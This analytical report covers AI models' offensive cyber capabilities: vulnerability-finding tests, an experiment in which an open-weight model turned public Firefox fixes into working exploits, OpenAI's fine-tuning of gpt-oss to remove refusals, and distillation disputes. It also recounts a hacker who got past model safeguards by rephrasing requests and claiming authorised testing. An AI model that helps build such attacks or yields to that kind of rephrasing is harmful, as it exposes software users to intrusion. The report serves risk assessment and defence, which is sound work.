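A model that reports a flaw in any code it is given would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. Chase Brower, an outside reader, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested seven models on the repaired code, most of them three times. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and together the models were right in 6 of 19 runs.

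False alarms matter a lot when a model searches a large program. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Suppose that 35 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 35 but raises a false alarm on 10% of the other files produces about 3,500 false reports, and only about one report in a hundred is right. If it raises false alarms on 0.1% of the other files, about half its reports are right.

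Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much selecting the relevant code in advance helps models find flaws. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the same two flaws, first in the complete file and then in an isolated function. Each model had eight attempts at each task. Three were flagship closed models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the other two were DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-Plus.

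When models were given the whole OpenBSD file, none of the 40 attempts fully explained the flaw, and only one, by Qwen, named the right function as its main finding. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw all eight times, but when it was given only the function containing the flaw, it explained at least two of the flaw's three parts in every attempt. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 identified a central part of the problem in two of eight attempts with the whole file and in all eight with only the function.

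Giving a model the relevant file is already a very big hint. The FreeBSD file has 1,653 lines and the kernel has about 7.5 million, so choosing that file rules out more than 99.9% of the code. Fort's prompts sometimes also told the model what kind of error to consider. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection to his test, and Fort himself calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

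Semgrep's test has a weakness in the other direction, because eight attempts are too few to detect a low success rate. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of attempts would fail eight in a row about two times in three, yet in a hundred attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Anthropic also relied on repetition, running its own system about a thousand times on OpenBSD, at a total cost of under $20,000, to find the showcase flaw and several dozen other problems. Semgrep also had no results for Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its test can't show how much better that model would have done.

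### When a scaffold does the pointing

In Anthropic's scaffold, the model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw, so nobody has to choose the code by hand. Separate copies of the model then examine the most promising files, run the program to check suspected flaws and write reports. A final copy reads each report and discards those that are wrong or trivial. Mythos Preview performed every step, but a scaffold can use a weaker model for the same steps.

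In *System Over Model*, Fort tried this with a deliberately simple scanner that examines every file. A cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. In a second request, the model uses that briefing to look for flaws. The model then reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence against it.

Fort first gave the scanner the complete FreeBSD file on which most of Semgrep's attempts had failed. Across six models with three runs each, it found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, it correctly did not report the flaw in 17 of 18 runs. The scaffold reduced sensitivity somewhat but led to far fewer false alarms. Without it, gpt-oss-20b had found the flaw in all three runs but had also wrongly reported it in the repaired code every time. With it, the model found the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false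 alarms.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel for ten hours, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model of that generation. Hundreds of candidate flaws remained after the automatic review. He used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several real bugs to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team began to investigate a memory error about 26 years old. The scans and tests cost less than $100 in total.

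This is good evidence that a scaffold can replace much of the human pointing. It doesn't show that the scanner would have found Anthropic's showcase flaw in practice, because Fort doesn't report where that flaw would have ranked among hundreds of candidates. Someone who reviewed only the top 40 might never have reached it. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE's full commercial system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL.

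Scaffolds have done less to close the gap in exploit development. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.6 had already found the Firefox flaws, so it didn't need help locating them, but it almost never turned them into working attacks. When Fort asked small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, they named sensible techniques, but none arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a tight space limit. Some proposed other routes, which Fort did not test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication alongside AISLE's and notes that neither ruled out an advantage for Mythos in building usable exploits.

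All the companies in this argument gain from their own conclusions. AISLE sells the kind of system that Fort considers more important than the model, and advertises its results against those of Anthropic and Google. Semgrep found that language models work best after a conventional scanner has picked out suspicious code, a result it called "not unwelcome". Anthropic sells access to the model it describes as exceptional.

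Outsiders can check some claims more easily than others. AISLE published its transcripts and scanner, and Semgrep published its test. Anthropic could not safely publish flaws that nobody had fixed, so it released cryptographic fingerprints of several undisclosed reports. Once Anthropic publishes a report, readers can confirm that it had the report in April, but until then they can't judge how serious the flaw is.

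### From a published fix to a working attack on Firefox

By October, an open-weight model could complete the step where the small models had stopped. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI on the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so fixes appear in the source code before the version containing them ships. Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can often work out which flaw a change repairs.

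Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on that version's release day. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave no further help. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model itself identified which changes concerned security and chose the flaws to use. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it elsewhere, without the visitor doing anything more than opening the page.

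GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so the $1,000 is what one more attack costs someone who already has a working set-up.

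The six successes are not fully independent, because every attack on the most recent versions also needed the same second flaw, an unpublished one that got the model past Firefox's normal protections. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. The second flaw also makes the result stronger evidence of skill. Pogorelec had reported doubts about GLM-5.3's discovery scores because the model remembered code from its training, but it could not have remembered a public account of this flaw, because none existed.

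Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 more on them. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. No company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked or refused any of the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could have done the same.

The experiment shows why even weekly updates can be too slow. The six versions were current for a total of 40 days, an average of just under seven days each. An attacker who needed the full two days to build an exploit would have had nearly five days to use it before the next version came out, and longer against anyone who delayed the update. An organisation that tests each update for two weeks before installing it would be exposed for two more weeks.

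Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the main release sooner, and avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine them. Hiding the source code offers only limited protection. In an earlier study, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built 8 complete attacks. It also built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same with Windows.

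The patch gap also limits the benefit of Project Glasswing. Finding 10,000 flaws makes software safer only after users install the fixes. Until then, anyone with GLM-5.3 can use the published fixes as clues to flaws in software that hasn't been updated.

### Whether restricting the strongest model still achieves anything

The case for restricting the model is that defenders get access before attackers do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, argued on the day of the announcement that the industry needed time to prepare. If criminals had received the model on the same day as Mozilla, they could have used the sandbox escapes before Mozilla knew about them. AISI similarly argues for letting defenders use the most capable closed systems before the same capabilities become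 available without safeguards.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls trying to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards and more into securing government and company systems. His best evidence is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was so bad at hiding that he edited his CV on the server he used for the attacks. He told the models he was doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 nine, and each time he got the work done by rephrasing the request.

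Uren concludes that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and that a developer can't tell a criminal from a legitimate tester by the request alone. Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups are not held back by any single task. They would gain more from a private assistant that helps with every stage of an attack than from a restricted model that is exceptional at one. On this view, the more important date was 16 June, when GLM-5.2 gave them such an assistant without any company monitoring how they used it.

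These arguments are convincing about everyday crime, but they don't show that the restriction on Mythos Preview failed. The hacker's victims were vulnerable to models that had been public for months. Mythos Preview could build attacks on well-defended software, which those models could not do, and Anthropic kept that ability from the public for nearly five months. Uren's example is also a better argument against relying on safeguards than against limiting access, because vetting users doesn't require guessing the intent behind each request. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on current Claude models, though patient rephrasing like the hacker's may be harder to stop.

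Fort objects that restriction also keeps the best tools from defenders. "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws," he writes. The objection is strongest for small open-source projects, which can't pay for a security team and had little chance of joining Glasswing. It is weaker where patching is the slow step, since a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports gains little from a tool that finds more flaws. Wider access would help such a maintainer only if the model also checked reports and wrote fixes.

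Both sides would probably change their minds based on the share of serious flaws that users had patched by the time an open-weight model could exploit them. If that share is high, restricting the model for a few months prevents many attacks. If it is close to the 6% suggested by the May figures, most of the benefit is lost unless patching speeds up. Nobody has published the share for late August, when the head start in exploit development ended.

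Restricting Mythos Preview now does little to stop an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. The case for restricting a newer model depends on what it can do that those two models can't. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, which K3.1 Pro failed to solve, so limiting access to that skill could still give defenders time.

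## gpt-oss: fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have that control, so it has to judge in advance what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The scores from that experiment are now out of date, but the experiment is still evidence about how much capability an attacker can add to a published model.

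### The simulated attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves to estimate how dangerous a well-resourced adversary could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated misuse by measuring how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates reveal little about the risk from a determined attacker, who can train the refusals away.

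OpenAI imagined an attacker who has technical experts, strong reinforcement-learning software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its in-house training system on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

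OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. In early tests, the model had trailed human experts most at finding these mistakes. OpenAI trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden piece of text. This version could use a web browser and a terminal with standard security tools, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions.

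OpenAI compared the biology version with its own closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It compared the cyber version only with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the capability threshold at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. But o3 was not OpenAI's most capable model in biology. The company had been treating its newer ChatGPT agent as High in that field since July.

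### Biology scores rose, mostly without biology training

The percentages below come from PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which transcribes them from the study's bar charts of biology scores. Each column from "Refusals removed" to "Biology training added" also includes the changes from the columns before it.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best of the three open rivals |
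|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 |

Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 points of the rise from 0 to 71.5% on long answers, because the released model had scored zero by declining to answer. On tacit knowledge, nearly all the gain came from the web browser. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, including only 2.6 on ProtocolQA, even though OpenAI had built training data specifically for that kind of task.

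The fine-tuned model roughly equalled o3 on the two knowledge tests. In their text, Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead on tacit knowledge, while PaperNotes and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, put it 1.2 points behind. It trailed o3 by 11 and 6.5 points on the two protocol tests and also fell short of human experts, whose 80th-percentile score on TroubleshootingBench was 36.4%. Because all of these tests are written, they can't show whether a novice could carry out the work. A later laboratory trial examined that directly.

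Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss was generally the strongest by a small margin. The comparison favoured gpt-oss because OpenAI did not give the other models a browser or extra training. With both, they would probably have scored higher than they did, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology text from the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. Like Moonshot's later removal of security data, the reduction had no clear effect on the skill it targeted.

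### Cyber scores barely moved

On professional-level CTF challenges, the cyber version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also tested models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

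Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the scores, such as training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again, using this formula for the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts:

solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

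Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. When α is 1, attempts are independent, and when it is less than 1, later attempts add less. For example, with p at 10%, reaching 75% takes about 13 attempts when α is 1 but about 173 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% on professional challenges after 367 attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on a private machine, but not while trying to stay hidden on a live network.

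The two changes that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding web browsing, did little for hacking. gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found information that helped it progress in only 4%. Browsing helps more in biology because the answers are often on the web, while solving a new hacking puzzle requires working on the target itself.

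Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. gpt-oss had already trained at length on general tasks of this kind, and training on 264 more puzzles did not fix these problems. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports a related result from a small experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, in which the base model learned more from security fine-tuning than the version that had already had general post-training.

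Three outside reviewers checked the method before release. One of them, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR's review was narrow because OpenAI considered only changes it could make within 14 working days and did not ask METR to consider groups that might retrain the model with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

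### Small models trained for security

Academic groups were getting much larger gains in the same months, but from weaker models and mostly on easier tests. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent's score on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school puzzles, by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using the equivalent of eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

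*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on simulated hacking sessions. One copy of a language model played the hacker, while another, which could see a public write-up of an old CTF challenge, imitated the computer's responses. The 6,188 write-ups produced 9,464 training examples. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used working challenges instead and got nearly the same result from only 486 examples.

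Two projects used newer models. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned public vulnerability records into training tasks and trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful solutions. In *CT0*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) trained a model of about four billion parameters that runs on one workstation and took about 314 processor-hours to build. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company that also makes the larger models in the same series.

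| Source | Specialised model | Parameters (billions) | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | General models on the same test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Cyber-Zero-32B | 32 | Three CTF sets, average | 22.0 | 33.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.4; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | CTF-Dojo-32B | 32 | Three CTF sets, average | 22.0 | 31.9 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 30.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | OpenAegis | 397 | CyberGym, one hour per task | 29.6 | 58.1 | GLM-5.2 43.3; Kimi K2.7 51.7 |
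| Mayoral-Vilches | alias3-micro | 4 | Cybench subtasks, five steps | 7.6 | 21.1 | Gemma-4 E4B 12.7; Claude Opus 5.5 29.2 |

The averages for the 2025 models combine benchmarks of very different difficulty. Cyber-Zero-32B solved 82.4% of the high-school puzzles in InterCode-CTF (up from 65.9% for its base model), 13.5% of the university-level ones in NYU CTF Bench (up from 4.7%) and 17.5% of the professional ones in Cybench (up from 5.0%). On CAISI's ability scale, those are gains of about 150, 200 and 240 points, so the model improved at least as much on the harder sets. It still failed more than four in five of the harder challenges, and its Cybench gain is only five more tasks out of 40.

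OpenAegis beat two larger open-weight models, but only under that project's conditions. GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% with one hour per task and 77.2% in Z.ai's own test, which had no time limit. Some of OpenAegis's training tasks came from the same public collections of software flaws that CyberGym uses, so familiarity with the affected programs may have helped it.

The test for alias3-micro allowed a single attempt of five steps with no extended reasoning. Under those limits, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29.2%, well below Mistral Large 4 at 54.4%, so the results are a poor guide to what large models can do with more time. But they show that a model small enough for one workstation can nearly triple its score with modest training.

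The 2025 scores look very low next to newer results. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, with a scaffold designed for exploitation and no extra training, solved 97.5% of Cybench on the first try. On the much harder ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 solved only 39 tasks with an ordinary public scaffold. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo predate ExploitGym, but their low scores on professional puzzles give little reason to expect that models of that size would have done well on it.

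### Whether the cyber result survives GLM-5.3

Z.ai's post-training greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking skill. With the same public scaffold, GLM-5.3 solved 130 ExploitGym tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved 39. OpenAI's result still describes what its team achieved with gpt-oss and 264 puzzles in 2025, but it doesn't support the broader claim that fine-tuning adds little in cybersecurity.

Z.ai's coding and agentic training also gave GLM-5.3 practice at the general skills where gpt-oss had fallen short. An attacker who trains a finished model only on security puzzles doesn't give it that practice. In this respect, a large post-training run is more like building a new model than adjusting an old one.

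How much a model can learn from training also depends on how often it succeeds at the start. Suppose a training run samples attempts at a task in groups of 16. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce at least one success to learn from in about 1.6% of groups, while a model that succeeds 5% of the time will do so in 56%. GLM-5.2 already solved about 4% of ExploitGym. gpt-oss had no unaided successes on OpenAI's cyber ranges, so training on similar tasks would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

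OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had ample computing power but little data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no examples of real zero-day flaws. Cybersecurity training data has since become much easier to produce. CTF-Dojo built working challenge environments in half a second each on average, a job that can take an expert an hour. Yang and colleagues published a complete recipe for turning vulnerability records into training tasks. An attacker with the same budget in late 2026 would have far more data to train on.

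Developers now include this kind of work in ordinary post-training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model must reproduce a specific real vulnerability. Its developer, Xiaomi, found that CyberGym's check for crashes before and after a patch sometimes rejects correct answers, so it checks the type of error and where in the code the crash occurs. Better grading makes each training task more useful, and few attackers would have the staff to develop it for hundreds of programs.

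Scaffolds also improve after a model's release, and a worst-case test run on release day can't include the later ones. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and listed this as a limitation. With DoGNAVY-Exploit's scaffold, GLM-5.2 solved 79 ExploitGym tasks, about twice the 39 it solved with the ordinary scaffold, although DoGNAVY-Exploit's developers ran theirs on only 225 tasks.

OpenAI asked what an attacker could add to a published model through further training. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai did the expensive training itself and published the result, so attackers only had to download it. This resembles METR's example of the biology start-up, except that Z.ai started from its own model.

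### Marginal risk over one release and over many

OpenAI made two arguments for releasing gpt-oss: the fine-tuned versions stayed below the High threshold, and the marginal risk was small because similar models were already available. The biology evidence supports both arguments reasonably well. For cybersecurity, OpenAI did not test any other developer's open-weight models, so its case rested on the low absolute scores. The comparison with o3 does not show that the marginal risk was low, because o3 is a closed model.

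OpenAI first used DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight baseline for biology, and the outside evaluator SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While OpenAI was still making the comparison, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out with scores close to those of gpt-oss. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no less dangerous than before.

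When developers repeat this reasoning over many releases, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 on a test of a hazardous skill, and a score of 60 would be dangerous. Every developer follows a rule that a new model may score at most three points above the best one already published. Ten releases could then raise the best score to 60 without anyone breaking the rule. If five developers each release two models a year, this could take one year. An online discussion, *marginal risk is bs*, makes the same point with ten companies that each add 1% of risk in a month, for a total of about 10%.

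*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release, while a "pre-AI" baseline stays fixed at, say, the technology of 2023. In the hypothetical case above, the tenth model adds three points measured against the moving baseline and 30 against one fixed at the start. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

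The scores that count as ordinary have already risen a lot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's open-weight coding model solved 25% of Cybench when allowed ten attempts per challenge, within the 17–27% range of its peers. GLM-5.2 with a good scaffold now solves nearly all of Cybench, so a new model could quadruple Meta's score and still give attackers nothing they can't already get.

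K3.1 Pro likewise added little marginal risk in exploit development because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already raised the baseline. One developer that ignores the rule can therefore raise the baseline for everyone who follows it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that one company's defection can erode standards suddenly by leading many others to lower their safeguards, and that standards can also erode through small steps that nobody notices.

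Scaling safety checks to a model's distance from the frontier has the same weakness. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only light measures for releases well below the closed frontier. Under that approach, a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skill would need less and less scrutiny as closed models improved, even if most software remained just as vulnerable to it. The framework does caution that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm a model will eventually cause.

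If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people and denies defenders its benefits, so the ratchet objection doesn't show that any single release decision is wrong. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, but a developer also needs a fixed limit on how dangerous any model it publishes may be. Wallace and colleagues accept this, and warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels even if no single release is a clear jump.

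OpenAI's High threshold could serve as that limit, but outsiders can't check it. The company told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose what they were or how it had chosen them, so nobody outside can tell whether it has raised them as models improved. One company's limit also doesn't bind the others. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations.

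## Distillation: whether copying a stronger model's outputs carries over its hazardous skills

A follower developer that is short of training data can get it from a stronger model through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers widely use the method, often to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run. Distillation would spread a hazardous skill early if that skill were easier to copy than general ability. The skill would spread late if the teacher's safeguards blocked the outputs needed to copy it.

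### What the student learns from

In the original form of distillation, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outside copiers usually see only the teacher's text, so they train the student to make that text more likely. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a 50% chance, and 0.11 if the student gave it a 90% chance. The formula is the same for every subject, so someone copying a model can teach the student hacking the same way as French grammar if the teacher supplies examples.

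A model's answers give a student model only the results, while its written reasoning also includes the steps that led to them. An agent's transcript adds the commands it ran and how it recovered when they failed. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, includes examples from both ends of this range. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. By February 2026, researchers at the university and the delivery company Meituan were training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several agents.

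*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of the reasoning. The gap is about 80 points on CAISI's ability scale. The test covers ordinary coding, and the two scores alone don't show how much the student gained from distillation overall.

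A student model's size limits how much it can learn from a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and a graduate-level science test, GPQA Diamond, for DeepSeek's R1 and four Qwen models distilled from it.

| Model | Parameters in use at a time (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
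| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student looks like a good copy of R1 on MATH, but its AIME score is little more than a third of R1's. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

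### Imitation and practice

In reinforcement learning, unlike distillation, a model learns from its own attempts. A student model that only imitates sees few examples of the mistakes it will make itself, so it learns little about how to recover from them. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra writes that distilled data mostly provides a "cold start", and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check.

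Distillation before reinforcement learning can still matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If distillation raises a model's success rate from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 28%.

The teacher model can also help set up the student's practice. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) alleges that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and score training data, and that Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement-learning environments. The American accusations therefore cover more than copying answers, and it is hard to tell how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation and how much from its own work.

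### The American allegations

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations of distillation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If that is right, a trailing developer can start copying a public model almost immediately, and most of its lag comes from the training that follows.

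The September report added campaigns by more companies. The table shows Anthropic's counts from both accounts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (millions) | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision |
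| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 0.15 | Reasoning, grading, answers acceptable to censors |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 0.4 | Coding and agent sessions |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 | Reasoning, training data, cyber skill |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 | Reasoning |

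Z.ai is the only company that Anthropic describes as targeting a hazardous skill, and it accounts for about 2% of the exchanges counted since March. Most of the traffic was aimed at coding and reasoning, which ordinary customers also pay for.

Anthropic bases these allegations on its own records, and the counts measure traffic rather than what any student model learned. In a ten-day stretch in June, for example, most of Z.ai's exchanges went to cleaning up text it had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* similarly points out that developers using distillation often spend many tokens refining a few good training examples. It calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed".

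The US government had made its own general accusation in April, in a White House memorandum on "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

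Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent with when the models were released. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, and Sonnet 4.5 came out even later. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every line of the advisory as established.

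For five of the six companies, the agencies list the skills they believe were copied. The lists include software engineering, mathematics, agentic functions, and legal and creative writing, but not hacking or biology.

### How China and others reply

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

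Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

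Neither ministry's reply addresses the fake accounts, and the fact that a technique is common doesn't show how a particular company used it. The stronger reply is that distillation explains only part of Chinese models' progress. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

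There is public evidence for those other factors. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described how limited access to chips had pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient designs. They rely heavily on models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the operation by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, that needs fewer computing resources. A company can't obtain these efficiency gains just by collecting a rival's answers. This evidence doesn't establish how much each factor contributed, and both estimates in the dispute come from unnamed people, with no published calculation for either.

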